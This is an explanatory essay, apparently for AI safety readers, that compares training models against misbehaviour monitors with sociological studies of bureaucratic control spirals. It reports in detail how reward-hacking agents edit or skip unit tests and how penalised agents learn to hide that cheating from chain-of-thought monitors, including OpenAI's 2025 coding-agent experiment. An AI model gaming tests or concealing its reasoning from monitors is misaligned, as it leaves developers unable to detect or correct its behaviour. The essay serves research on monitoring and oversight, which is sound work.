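# Training AI models against monitors, compared with self-reinforcing control in bureaucracies

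## How a monitor becomes part of a model's training

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads an AI model's reasoning, actions or internal activity and flags misbehaviour. To discourage misbehaviour, a developer can train the model against the monitor, which means lowering the model's reward for every flag. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may continue in ways the monitor misses. The developer cannot easily tell which has happened, because there are fewer flags in both cases.

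Mid-twentieth-century sociologists described a comparable pattern among people at work. The best-known cases are the factory Gouldner studied and the French agencies Crozier studied, where rules led to more rules. In a control spiral, control provokes adaptation, the adaptation brings tighter control, and the tighter control makes the adaptation worse. Whether AI training can produce such a spiral depends on details of how models learn.

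### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A language model starts out by learning to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a score, the reward, determines which of its attempts the training strengthens. In one widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt gets a reward. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group, using a formula that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) sets out:

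advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. After comparing the attempts, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

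The volumes are large even in small experiments. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems for 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. That comes to about 100,000 programs. Nobody reads that many, so the reward was automatic: 3 points for code that passed its unit tests and half a point for code that compiled. (Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code and check the results.)

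The developer wants working code, and passing the tests is a stand-in for it. Reward hacking means earning a high training reward without doing the task as intended. In the environment that Wong and colleagues built, a model could replace the function that ran the tests so that any program would pass. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows an agent that had to make a body of code pass its tests and instead added a setting that skipped them all.

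That agent wrote its plan in its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Older chat models produced one when a user asked them to think step by step, but developers train today's reasoning models to do so by default. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning in effect searches for chains of thought that help the model reach a high-scoring answer, and training normally doesn't penalise anything the model writes there. As a result, a model that plans to cheat often says so openly in its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor chains of thought for this reason, but warns that doing so misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working.

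### How often a monitor is right

A monitor may read the model's chain of thought, its actions (commands, code, final answers) or both. A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's internal activity instead. Most monitors return a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which it counts as a flag.

A monitor's recall is the share of actual misbehaviour it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest attempts it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Wong and colleagues set their threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of honest attempts in a calibration set. At that rate, if the model never cheated, the monitor would wrongly flag about 13 of the 256 attempts in each training step.

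Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when cheating is rare. If 2 attempts in 100 are cheats, a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate, but its recall, the share of cheats it catches, is zero. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore multiply recall by the share of honest attempts that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that correctly classifies 99% of cheats and 99% of honest attempts scores 0.98, however rare cheating is. To compute recall, researchers need a source other than the monitor to tell them which attempts were cheats. Guan and colleagues partly use tasks whose tests no honest program can pass, so any attempt that passes must be a cheat.

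Recall also varies with what the monitor reads. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It caught 81% of the violations when it read only the actions, but 49% when it also read the full chain of thought. Guan and colleagues found the opposite across a suite of 24 environments, where monitors did much better with the chain of thought than without it. OpenAI has not published the number of records in the AISI comparison or a reason for the drop, so the result is best taken as a warning that more text can make a monitor worse.

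### Watching, rejecting and penalising

A developer who has a monitor can do three different things with its flags.

One option is to use the monitor only to watch training, sending its flags to people without changing the reward. OpenAI describes this practice in *How we measure alignment*. The company's staff track the rate of misalignment flags during a training run and use it to decide whether to continue or modify the run. In the run OpenAI described in 2025, the monitored model found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments, and staff fixed the underlying bugs by hand.

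A monitor can also reject outputs after training. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that block an agent's actions before they do harm as a core approach to oversight. The benefit is easy to estimate from the monitor's measured error rates, because the model's weights are now fixed and can't adjust to the blocking. For example, if 10 of 100 outputs are cheats, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate blocks 8 of the cheats and 4 or 5 honest outputs. Cheats then make up about 2% of the remaining outputs, down from 10%.

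The remaining use of a flag is to lower the reward, and this is the only use that changes what the model learns. The flag enters the formula above and lowers the flagged attempt's score relative to its group. Training then adjusts the weights to make similar attempts less likely.

Rejecting flagged attempts changes what a model learns if it happens during training. Wong and colleagues also tried this, dropping flagged attempts instead of penalising them. The model then learns from the attempts left in the group, including cheats that the monitor missed. Using a monitor only to watch training can also affect the result. A developer who abandons every run with many flags and starts again is selecting for runs with few. This selection is far weaker because it chooses among a handful of finished models rather than a hundred thousand attempts.

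### What the penalty rewards

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one programming problem. One attempt honestly fails the tests, one honestly passes, and two pass by cheating. The monitor flags one of the two cheats. Passing earns 1 point, and in the penalised version a flag subtracts 1 point.

| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Difference from average (0.75) | Reward with penalty | Difference from average (0.5) |
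|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Honest success | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Flagged cheat | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unflagged cheat | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |

The penalty makes the flagged cheat less likely. It also doubles the push towards the unflagged cheat, from 0.25 to 0.5, because taking a point from one attempt lowers the average against which the algorithm measures the others. The honest success gets the same increase. No size of penalty can separate these two attempts, since neither is flagged, so the developer in effect rewards any passed test without a flag. Dividing by the standard deviation changes 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.58 and 1, but the two attempts remain tied.

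If the four kinds of attempt start out equally common and training goes on for long enough, the honest failures disappear with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, the other three kinds each make up a third of attempts, so two thirds of attempts are cheats, and the monitor would still flag half of those cheats. With the penalty, the flagged cheats disappear too, leaving equal numbers of honest successes and unflagged cheats. The penalty therefore reduces cheating from two thirds of attempts to one half, but it also reduces the monitor's recall from one half to zero.

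This calculation assumes that the unflagged cheat belongs to a blind spot, a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor regularly misses. If the monitor missed cheats purely by chance, every kind of cheat would be flagged half the time and earn 0.5 on average, against 1 for an honest success, so training would reduce all cheating. The calculation also assumes that the model can succeed honestly. On a hard problem, a group of 16 attempts may contain no honest success, and then only unflagged cheats score above the average. False positives do similar damage. If the monitor wrongly flags the honest success in the table, the unflagged cheat becomes the only attempt with any reward, at 0.75 above the average.

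None of this requires a model that wants to deceive anyone. The algorithm raises the probability of whatever outputs scored well, together with any habit those outputs happen to share. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this in an equation borrowed from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off the output itself, the change in its average level over a training step is

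ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. A positive covariance means that the outputs carrying the trait are, on the whole, the ones becoming more likely, and then the trait spreads. To test the equation, they trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each question came with a suggested answer, and they rewarded only correct answers. Where the suggestions had been right at least half the time, the trained models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion as well. The reward contained nothing about suggestions. Silence about a cheat can spread in the same way once silent cheats are the ones that keep their points.

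Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that training selects a pattern in a model to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. On this account, describing a model's motivations is a convenient way to predict its outputs, not a claim about what goes on inside it. A model could also reason explicitly about its monitor and try to evade it. The arithmetic above would be the same, though a model that can work out what its monitor looks for would presumably find a blind spot sooner than one that finds it by chance.

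### Monitorability and obfuscation

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Guan and colleagues stress that monitorability depends on both the model's output and the monitor's ability to use it. For example, reasoning written in French may contain everything relevant but be useless to a monitor that cannot process French. They also distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning matches the computation inside the model. A chain of thought can omit much of that computation and still reveal that the model is cheating.

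Obfuscation means that misbehaviour continues while the signs a monitor relies on disappear. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* uses the word this way for chains of thought that contain bad behaviour the monitor cannot detect. The standard example is OpenAI's 2025 experiment on penalising a coding agent's reasoning. A developer who looks only at the monitor cannot tell obfuscation from success. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports training runs that differed only in their random seed and all ended with a very low monitor reading, even though the model hacked little in some runs and did almost nothing but hack in others.

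Researchers disagree about how much weight this risk should carry. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours more openness to such training because a signal correlated with good behaviour can help produce it, but concedes that the training also partly optimises for obfuscated misbehaviour. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, is more pessimistic. According to his host's summary of the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thinks that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that developers cannot yet count on any of the available fixes.

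A control spiral would occur only if developers responded to evasion with stronger monitors or heavier penalties, and these made the evasion worse. Sociologists found that rules set off a similar sequence among factory workers and officials. Penalizing a model might set off the whole sequence too, or only part of it.

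## How rules bred more rules in Gouldner's factory and Crozier's French agencies

Most sociological accounts of bureaucracy start from Max Weber, who described an ideal type of organisation with general rules, a clear hierarchy and salaried experts hired for their technical skill. He considered such organisations better than the alternatives, largely because they are precise and predictable. From the 1930s, other sociologists began to study how the rules affected the people who worked under them. They found that rules could defeat their own purpose and then lead to more rules, but they disagreed about how. In one account, officials follow the rules too faithfully. In another, workers under close supervision lose the will to do their jobs well, and in a third, people exploit whatever the rules don't cover. The differences matter for the comparison with AI training, because an official who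 follows rules too faithfully has little in common with a model that learns to cheat without being flagged.

### When following the rule becomes the goal

An organisation needs its officials to be reliable, since other people's work depends on what they do. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, took this need as the starting point of an essay that dates from 1940. Bureaucracies, he argued, foster a strong devotion to duty and procedure, and they usually foster more of it than the work technically requires. He compared the surplus to the safety margin that an engineer allows in the supports of a bridge. In an office, however, the surplus has a side effect: officials transfer their devotion from the aims of the organisation to the details of the rules. Merton's term for this is goal displacement, which means following a rule as an end in itself instead of as a means. He set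 out the process in four steps:

1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably and keep strictly to the regulations.
2. Their devotion turns the rules into absolutes, which officials no longer relate to any purpose.
3. Officials then adapt badly to special cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The same habits that make the organisation efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases.

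His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd. He had travelled on an American-flagged ship, with an American expedition, to a region that Americans had explored and occupied. But the bureau explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question on which it had no authority.

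The officials' fault in this case was over-conformity. They did not cheat or hide anything, so someone who checked their work for violations of the residence rule would have found none. A similar fault in AI models may be reward-seeking, which means acting on what the model believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers.

Merton traced the fault to how bureaucracies train and pay their staff. He borrowed the phrase "trained incapacity" from the economist Thorstein Veblen to describe skills that become a handicap when conditions change. His example, taken from the critic Kenneth Burke, was of chickens that have learned to connect a bell with food and so also come when it is rung for slaughter. Officials learn to follow rules in a similar way, because seniority, pensions and regular pay rises reward a career without irregularities. Together, these rewards make officials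 timid and conservative.

The essay also describes a case much closer to evasion. If an elected superior tries to dominate his officials, they may bring him so many documents that he cannot sign them all, let alone read them. They comply with his wish to supervise but make the supervision worthless. However, Merton explained this as a group defending its standing and did not derive it from goal displacement.

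Merton did not argue that the failures of officials lead managers to tighten the rules. Crozier (1964), in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, thought this step was implicit in Merton's account, because rigid behaviour, poor results and quarrels with the public all strengthen the case for more control. He credited the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon with noticing the implication first, and claimed only the image of a "vicious circle" for himself. He also pointed out two questions that Merton had left open: why managers keep a system that does not give them the results they want, and why organisations do not get steadily worse if failure brings more control and control brings more failure. Anyone who expects a control spiral in AI training also has to answer the second question.

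### Closer supervision at a gypsum plant

Alvin Gouldner and a team of researchers studied the Oscar Center plant of the General Gypsum Company between 1948 and 1951. *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* (Burawoy, 1982) retells what happened there. Under a manager known as Old Doug, the plant had few rules and seldom enforced them. Management was lenient, and in return workers were cooperative and loyal. After Old Doug died in 1948, his successor, Peel, introduced new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. He limited how freely workers could change jobs within the plant and stopped letting injured workers recover in the sample room. Peel knew that head office would judge him by impersonal standards of performance, and he could use the rules to justify his actions and to check on subordinates he did not trust.

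Gouldner's explanation of why rules persist, as Crozier summarises it, is a loop:

- Managers who see little motivation among workers supervise them closely, and the supervision causes tension.
- Impersonal rules ease the tension, presumably because a worker resents a rulebook less than a personal order.
- The rules do nothing about the underlying conflict, and they reinforce the low motivation.
- Low motivation and poor performance make close supervision seem necessary again.

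A rule can lower effort because a worker can use it to work out the least he must do. If he has no other reason to try, he can do exactly that much, and his foreman has no grounds for disciplining him. The foreman wants effort but can enforce only the rule, so all he can do is watch more closely. A developer who rewards a model whenever it passes a test without being flagged by the monitor is in a similar position.

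The two processes follow at most the same sequence, because their causes differ. Gouldner's loop depends on workers' feelings about supervision, since closer supervision would not lower their effort without resentment or indifference. The penalty's effect on a model comes from arithmetic and does not depend on such feelings, so evidence that supervision demoralises people is not evidence that a penalty will make a model cheat more.

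At Oscar Center the sequence ended in a wildcat strike, one that the workers' union had not authorised. It came two years after the researchers arrived, when another manager had replaced Peel. According to Burawoy, grievances and broken promises had accumulated, new machines had increased the pace of work, and foremen had begun to do production jobs themselves, which the workers experienced as a form of close supervision. Management could have set the speed of the machines jointly with the workers, which might have raised morale. Gouldner observed that managers instead chose only remedies they could control themselves, because joint decisions would have infringed on what they regarded as their rights. This is one answer to Crozier's question about why managers persist with control that works badly.

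Burawoy doubts that the change of manager explains as much as Gouldner thought. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the lenient regime. The company had started installing $1.5 million worth of new machinery shortly before Old Doug died. Competition had grown after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. He thinks it quite conceivable that the strict regime would have come under Old Doug too. Because so much changed at once, a study of one plant cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

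### What the rules could not cover

Michel Crozier studied two French public bodies, which he called the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly. He criticized earlier writers for treating workers as passive, as if they only reacted to imposed rules with frustration or rigid habits. In a passage that AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon* quotes, he says that a human being has a head as well as a hand and a heart, and so "is free to play his own game". On this view, Merton's rigid clerk is behaving sensibly. He follows his instructions to the letter because they protect him from harsh treatment if something goes wrong.

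Crozier identified four elements that together keep the vicious circle stable.

Impersonal rules governed careers in both of Crozier's agencies. Competitive examinations decided promotion from one main category of staff to another, and seniority decided jobs, transfers and promotions within each category. In the Clerical Agency, rules also fixed each operation of routine work and the order in which staff performed it. A superior who cannot change a subordinate's work or career has little power over him, and the subordinate has little to bargain with either. Both become more independent of each other but lose all initiative. Yet the rules never cover everything, as French public employees have repeatedly shown with the *grève du zèle*, a strike in which they bring work to a halt by following every regulation to the letter.

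**Centralised decisions.** Someone has to interpret and change the rules, and decide what they leave open. If that person works alongside the people a decision affects, they can apply pressure, and the decision is no longer impersonal. Such decisions therefore tend to move up the hierarchy. In the Industrial Monopoly, the director and assistant director had to decide all the problems of the shop floor, though they could have no first-hand knowledge of them. The people who did know the problems lacked the power to experiment.

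Each level of the hierarchy has little contact with those above and below it. Superiors have lost most of their control over the individual, so his peers discipline him instead. In the Monopoly, members of the same group gave very similar answers on every matter important to the group, though some privately disagreed with the position they took in public. A group bargains better if it can present its own part of the work as an end in itself. Crozier therefore explained goal displacement partly as a tactic, whereas Merton had attributed it to training and sentiment.

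Rules and centralisation cannot remove all uncertainty, and whoever controls what remains gains power over the people whose work it affects. This parallel power lies outside the official hierarchy and often conflicts with it. It is greater when such uncertainty is rarer, because people in a system where almost everything is predictable have few other ways to influence one another.

The maintenance men of the Industrial Monopoly are Crozier's main example of this last element. A rule can specify what a production worker does at a machine and who gets the next promotion, but not when the machine will fail, what will be wrong with it or how long an honest repair will take. The maintenance men's privileges, as Crozier put it, came from the impossibility of introducing a rule. Regulating everyone else increased those privileges, because supervisors, who in another factory might have had some influence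 over repairs, had lost most of their authority to the rules and could not easily interfere.

The effects on the two groups were very different. The lower supervisors had largely withdrawn from their work. They rarely held strong opinions, took no pride in any part of the job, and mostly did not even emphasise the duties they could perform without the maintenance men's interference. The few who fought back were the most dissatisfied supervisors and the only ones who still cared about the Monopoly's affairs. The maintenance men were highly committed and practical, and more intent on getting results than almost anyone else. They also firmly opposed change, because any reform of the system threatened their position.

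Privileges of this kind frustrate the people who depend on those who hold them, and in Crozier's account this frustration adds to the demand for more impersonal rules and centralisation. But rules can't regulate the maintenance men's work, so new ones only restrict everyone else further and make them more dependent on the maintenance men.

Of all the sociological cases, this one is closest to the blind spot in the penalty arithmetic, where penalizing the flagged cheat doubled the push towards the unflagged one. In both cases, tighter control of what the controller can see increases the value of what he can't. Unlike a training algorithm, the maintenance men understood their advantage and defended it. A developer may also be better placed than the Monopoly's directors, because he can sometimes build a monitor that covers the blind spot, while the directors had no rule that could cover repairs.

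### Why such organisations do not learn from their errors

In a normal organisation, someone notices an error, the information reaches a person who can act on it, and that person changes the procedure. Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one "that cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors". In such an organisation, a rule that fails to deal with a case creates pressure for a more complete, precise and binding rule.

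Crozier's reasons follow from the four elements. The staff who see the error have no power to change anything. The people at the top hear about it late or not at all, since the strata barely communicate, and they can respond only with more rules and more centralisation. The groups who face the problem directly, he argued, use it to argue for a better position and defend the particular rigidities that protect them, rather than asking for more freedom to solve it.

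In the Clerical Agency, decisions moved up the hierarchy in small steps. Staff under close supervision grew frustrated because they could not discuss the decisions that affected them. Their superiors did not feel secure enough to face them, so decisions moved up one level. This reduced open tension, because the new decision-makers never had to meet the staff affected. But the staff remained frustrated, which created more pressure to move decisions up.

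Crozier argues that organisations do not deteriorate without end because failures reinforce the circle only within a certain margin. A crisis follows when failures exceed that margin, and it may start inside the organisation or come from a war or a political upheaval. For a short time personal authority overrides the rules, and somebody at the top imposes a reform on the whole organisation at once, including the parts that had no problem. The reform often removes local privileges and leaves the organisation more centralised than before. Bureaucracies therefore alternate between long periods of routine and short crises.

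Crozier also limited his claims to what he had seen in France. He attributed much of the pattern there to a French fear of dependence and dislike of face-to-face authority, which make impersonal rules attractive even when they work badly. He expected other societies to produce different vicious circles. For example, he thought that where people accept authority but resist it passively, controls might pile up on top of earlier controls, a pattern he attributed to Russian and Soviet bureaucracy. Nothing like the French fear of dependence affects how a training algorithm updates a model, but it could conceivably affect the people who run the training and have to decide what to do when a control fails.

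### Rules that people accepted

Some rules at the gypsum plant produced no spiral. Gouldner sorted the plant's rules into patterns, which Burawoy illustrates with one rule each. The no-smoking rule was "mock" bureaucracy because everyone ignored it except when the safety inspector visited. The rule against absenteeism was "punishment-centred" because management enforced it against the workers' wishes. The safety rules were "representative" because management and workers had agreed on them, and workers pressed for safety rules that bound their supervisors. According to Simon & Schuster's summary of Gouldner's book, *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, workers obeyed representative rules and resisted punishment-centred ones.

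Resistance did not always lead to tighter control. The miners at Oscar Center, who worked underground, openly defeated the absenteeism rule rather than just appearing to comply with it. Gouldner attributed their success to solidarity and to a shared belief that people who do dangerous work are entitled to some latitude. Burawoy adds that the work itself was hard to regulate and that the miners seem to have earned a group piece rate. He also notes that mine owners in South Africa imposed military discipline on black workers with few rights, so danger and solidarity do not protect miners everywhere.

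It is less clear how far the safety rules generalise. Burawoy argues that representative rules assume management and workers want the same things. Neither side wants accidents, but management may want to keep its right to organise the work, and workers may not accept management's idea of a fair day's effort. Crozier also thought Gouldner had too little evidence to conclude that rules based on expertise escape the vicious circle.

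In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) reviewed studies of how written rules and procedures affect employees and found both harms and benefits. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more formal rules were associated with more absences, more stress and less job satisfaction. Among social service workers, they were associated with feelings of powerlessness. Other studies found that formal procedures reduced alienation among professionals by clarifying what their jobs required, and that physicians and forest rangers with more formal procedures were more satisfied. Rules also did not reliably suppress innovation. In a meta-analysis, most of the evidence from manufacturing firms linked more formal rules to more innovation.

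Part of the explanation may be that detailed rules suit routine work better than varied work. Adler and Borys thought this insufficient and proposed distinguishing rules by their purpose. Enabling rules help employees master their tasks, while coercive rules extract effort and compliance from them. Adler and Borys saw Gouldner's types as a possible starting point, but objected to his idea that a conflict of interest makes a rule punitive, because punitive rules often create the conflict.

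The reviewed studies mostly measured attitudes, so they cannot establish how often employees evade rules. They are still evidence against Gouldner's loop as a general law, because the loop depends on rules keeping motivation low. Crozier conceded that many large private firms regulated tasks in great detail without much ritualism among their staff. He also described the sociologist Philip Selznick's finding that the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency, kept such problems in check by giving outside interests and internal experts a share in decisions and by spreading a common ideology among its staff.

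A model in training does not help write its monitor's rules. The closest equivalent to a rule that workers accept is perhaps a penalty on cheating when honest work would earn as much reward, because complying then does not reduce the model's reward.

### Four links of a control spiral

Goal displacement, Gouldner's loop and Crozier's vicious circle have too little in common to serve as a single yardstick for AI training. What one can take from them is a test with four links, all of which must hold before a case counts as a control spiral:

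1. A controller imposes control on what he can observe.
2. The controlled party satisfies the control while the unwanted conduct continues.
3. The controller tightens the control.
4. The tightening makes the conduct in link 2 worse.

Links 1 and 2 together describe a single evasion, such as obfuscation in AI training. Link 3 depends on a decision by people, and a developer who sees the evasion may instead fix the task or stop the training. Link 4 separates a spiral from an evasion that simply survives a second attempt to stop it. Establishing link 4 requires comparing the hidden conduct under tighter control with what it would have been under the old control. Counting the offences caught is not enough, because closer inspection also finds more of what was already there.

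Balchen's case lacks link 2 because the naturalisation officials had no forbidden conduct to conceal. The safety rules at Oscar Center also lack it, because workers obeyed them. Gouldner's general account of supervision and Crozier's account of the Monopoly include all four links, but the evidence for link 4 is weak in both. Neither man had a comparable plant or agency where managers left the rules unchanged. Both inferred from interviews and observation that tighter control had made matters worse. At Oscar Center, new machines and a weaker labour market could have had the same effect.

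In AI training, a researcher can make the missing comparison by running the same training twice with different penalties. In the earlier example of four attempts at a programming problem, a penalty of 1 point raised the share of unflagged cheats from one third of attempts to one half. Suppose the developer tightens the control by doubling the penalty to 2 points. The flagged cheat's reward falls to −1 and the group's average to 0.25, so the honest success and the unflagged cheat both score 0.75 above the average. Because they are still tied, training again ends with each making up half of the attempts. The heavier penalty removes flagged cheats faster but doesn't change the amount of hidden cheating, so in this example the first three links hold and the fourth fails.

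## OpenAI's 2025 experiment on penalising a coding agent's reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a coding agent. Both were rewarded for passing tests, but one was also penalised when a monitor that read its reasoning flagged it. The penalised agent cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. The researchers had good reason to try the monitor as part of the reward, because a similar one had just worked very well when it only observed a much larger training run.

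### Monitoring a frontier model

In that larger run, OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, a reasoning model in the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The model had to add features to a codebase until all the unit tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model that was a much weaker programmer and had no special training for the job. The researchers used the first prompt they tried, which gave GPT-4o the record of an attempt, described the model as a student, and asked whether the student had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded part of the program to get past them.

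To measure recall, the researchers used the two hacks that had spread to nearly all of the training environments. In one, the model ended the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it made the testing software skip tests. Both hacks left recognisable text in the code, so once the researchers knew about them, a simple text search could find them.

| Monitor | What it read | Recall on early exits | Recall on skipped tests | Recall on both hacks | Approximate precision |
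|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

GPT-4o missed 5% of these cheats with access to the reasoning and 40% without it. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught few of them even with the reasoning, but it often failed to return a verdict, so it may have struggled with long instructions. The figures for precision, the share of flags that are correct, are approximate because the text search recognised only two hacks, so a correct flag for any other hack would have counted as wrong.

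According to Baker and colleagues, the reasoning is valuable because a language model continues the text already there. If it has just written that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to write a proper solution.

The 95% recall applies to two hacks that were easy to recognise in hindsight. People would probably have found both without a monitor. The researchers noticed the early exits at the same time as GPT-4o, and thought they would have found the skipped tests soon after it did. GPT-4o also flagged rarer hacks that worked only on particular problems, for example where the tests covered very little or someone had left a reference solution among the files. Its recall on those is unknown. The researchers had come across few coding hacks that it missed, but had not searched systematically.

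The researchers also published two cases that the GPT-4o monitor missed. In both, it noticed the suspicious code but still passed the attempt. One attempt also contained some working code, and in the other GPT-4o thought the skipped tests covered optional features. The researchers expected a stricter prompt or a majority vote among several readings to help. A vote would help if such misses happened by chance, but not if partly working code regularly misled the monitor, because most readings would then make the same mistake.

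### An agent that could edit its own tests

If writing down a plan to cheat makes cheating more likely, discouraging the plan might discourage the cheating. But the model might also learn to cheat without writing the plan down. The researchers tested this with a less capable agent on the same kind of coding task. Each task supplied a small codebase with some failing tests, and the agent earned its reward by making all of them pass. The researchers deliberately left the tests and the testing software editable, but told the agent in the prompt not to touch them.

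This arrangement gave them a measure of cheating that did not depend on the monitor. They counted an attempt as cheating if it met two conditions:

- all the tests passed in the state in which the agent had left them;
- at least one test failed after the researchers had reversed the agent's changes to the tests.

The measure therefore does not count an agent as cheating if it tampered with a test but also wrote correct code, or if it left the tests alone and wrote code that merely returned the expected answers. This makes the measure a lower bound on cheating. The researchers considered it good enough because they inspected the attempts and found that editing the tests was the hack the agent learned most easily.

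GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the agent's reasoning. The researchers wanted to see how a penalty affects reasoning when the monitor can't also see the code. The reward depended only on the tests in the baseline run, but in the penalised run the agent had to pass all of them without triggering the monitor. As in the earlier example of four attempts at a programming problem, a flag cancelled the reward for passing.

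### Less cheating, and almost none of it visible

The baseline agent cheated more as training went on, because changing a test was easier than repairing the code. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every cheat, although nobody had improved it. Its recall rose because the agent stated its plans more plainly as it cheated more, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from stating them.

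The penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the baseline agent throughout training, and it cheated less. But the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's summary, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. The agent's reasoning typically read like ordinary debugging, with possible causes and files to check, and then the agent changed a test so that it would pass whatever the code did.

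Whether this counts as an improvement depends on which quantity matters. The share of attempts that are undetected cheats is

undetected cheating = cheating rate × (1 − recall)

Baker and colleagues show the cheating rates as curves and give no single figure for either agent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the baseline agent cheats in 60% of its attempts and the monitor catches 98% of those cheats. Undetected cheats then make up 1.2% of all attempts. If the penalised agent cheats in 40% of its attempts and the monitor catches 2% of those cheats, undetected cheats make up about 39% of all attempts. Undetected cheating has increased more than thirtyfold, even though total cheating has fallen by a third.

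Penalising the agent's reasoning deprives a developer of the information needed to fix the environment or block the output. The penalised agent is still the better one for a developer who would have ignored the monitor's flags anyway.

The experiment does not show whether the agent had the hidden intent that OpenAI describes. The agent may have decided to edit the test and left the decision out of its reasoning, or training may have given it a habit of editing tests without first deciding to. A monitor that reads only text could not distinguish the two.

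### Rejecting flagged solutions instead

A direct comparison of the two agents is unfair to the baseline, because a developer who has a monitor could also use it after training to reject flagged solutions. The researchers simulated this for both agents. Each agent wrote a solution, and the monitor read its reasoning. If the monitor flagged the solution, the agent tried again, up to 32 attempts in total. They recorded how often the first accepted solution was honest and correct, how often it was a cheat, and how often the monitor rejected all 32.

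Rejecting flagged outputs made almost no difference to the penalised agent, which had already learned to avoid being flagged. It removed most of the baseline agent's cheating. With these outputs rejected, how the two agents compared depended on the stage of training.

Early in training, the penalised agent gave more honest solutions than the baseline agent did with rejection, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating began to rise quickly, while cheating among the baseline agent's accepted solutions stayed at the same low level.

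By the middle of training, the baseline agent often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts. If the attempts at a task are independent, the monitor must reject about 98% of them to give an even chance of 32 rejections in a row (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Neither approach worked well late in training. Rejection may leave the developer with no solution after 32 attempts, but the developer can see that it failed, whereas the penalty produces a solution that the monitor has approved and that may well be a cheat.

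Both approaches use the same monitor for the same purpose, but they diverge because only reinforcement learning can change the ratio of honest solutions to unflagged cheats. Rejection removes the flagged solutions and leaves the others in their original proportions. If an agent produces ten honest solutions for every unflagged cheat, the accepted solutions will show the same ratio. Baker and colleagues point out that during reinforcement learning, the balance can shift towards whichever is easier to learn and earns more reward.

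This ratio stayed fixed in the example of four attempts, but that example had only one problem. Real training covers many problems, and the agent cannot solve some of them honestly. Changing a test works on nearly every problem, whereas an honest repair has to be worked out afresh each time. An agent that learns to cheat on one problem without revealing it in its reasoning can therefore do the same on the next. This probably explains why the penalty worked at first and then stopped working, although the researchers did not test the explanation separately.

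The researchers could see the turning point only because they could reverse the changes to the tests. With a measure like that, a developer could stop training before the turn and keep the early gains. Most training has no such measure, and the turn would not have shown up in the monitor's flags. There is also no reason to expect the turn at the same point in another run, because "a quarter of the way through" depends on how long this run was.

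### Conditions behind the result

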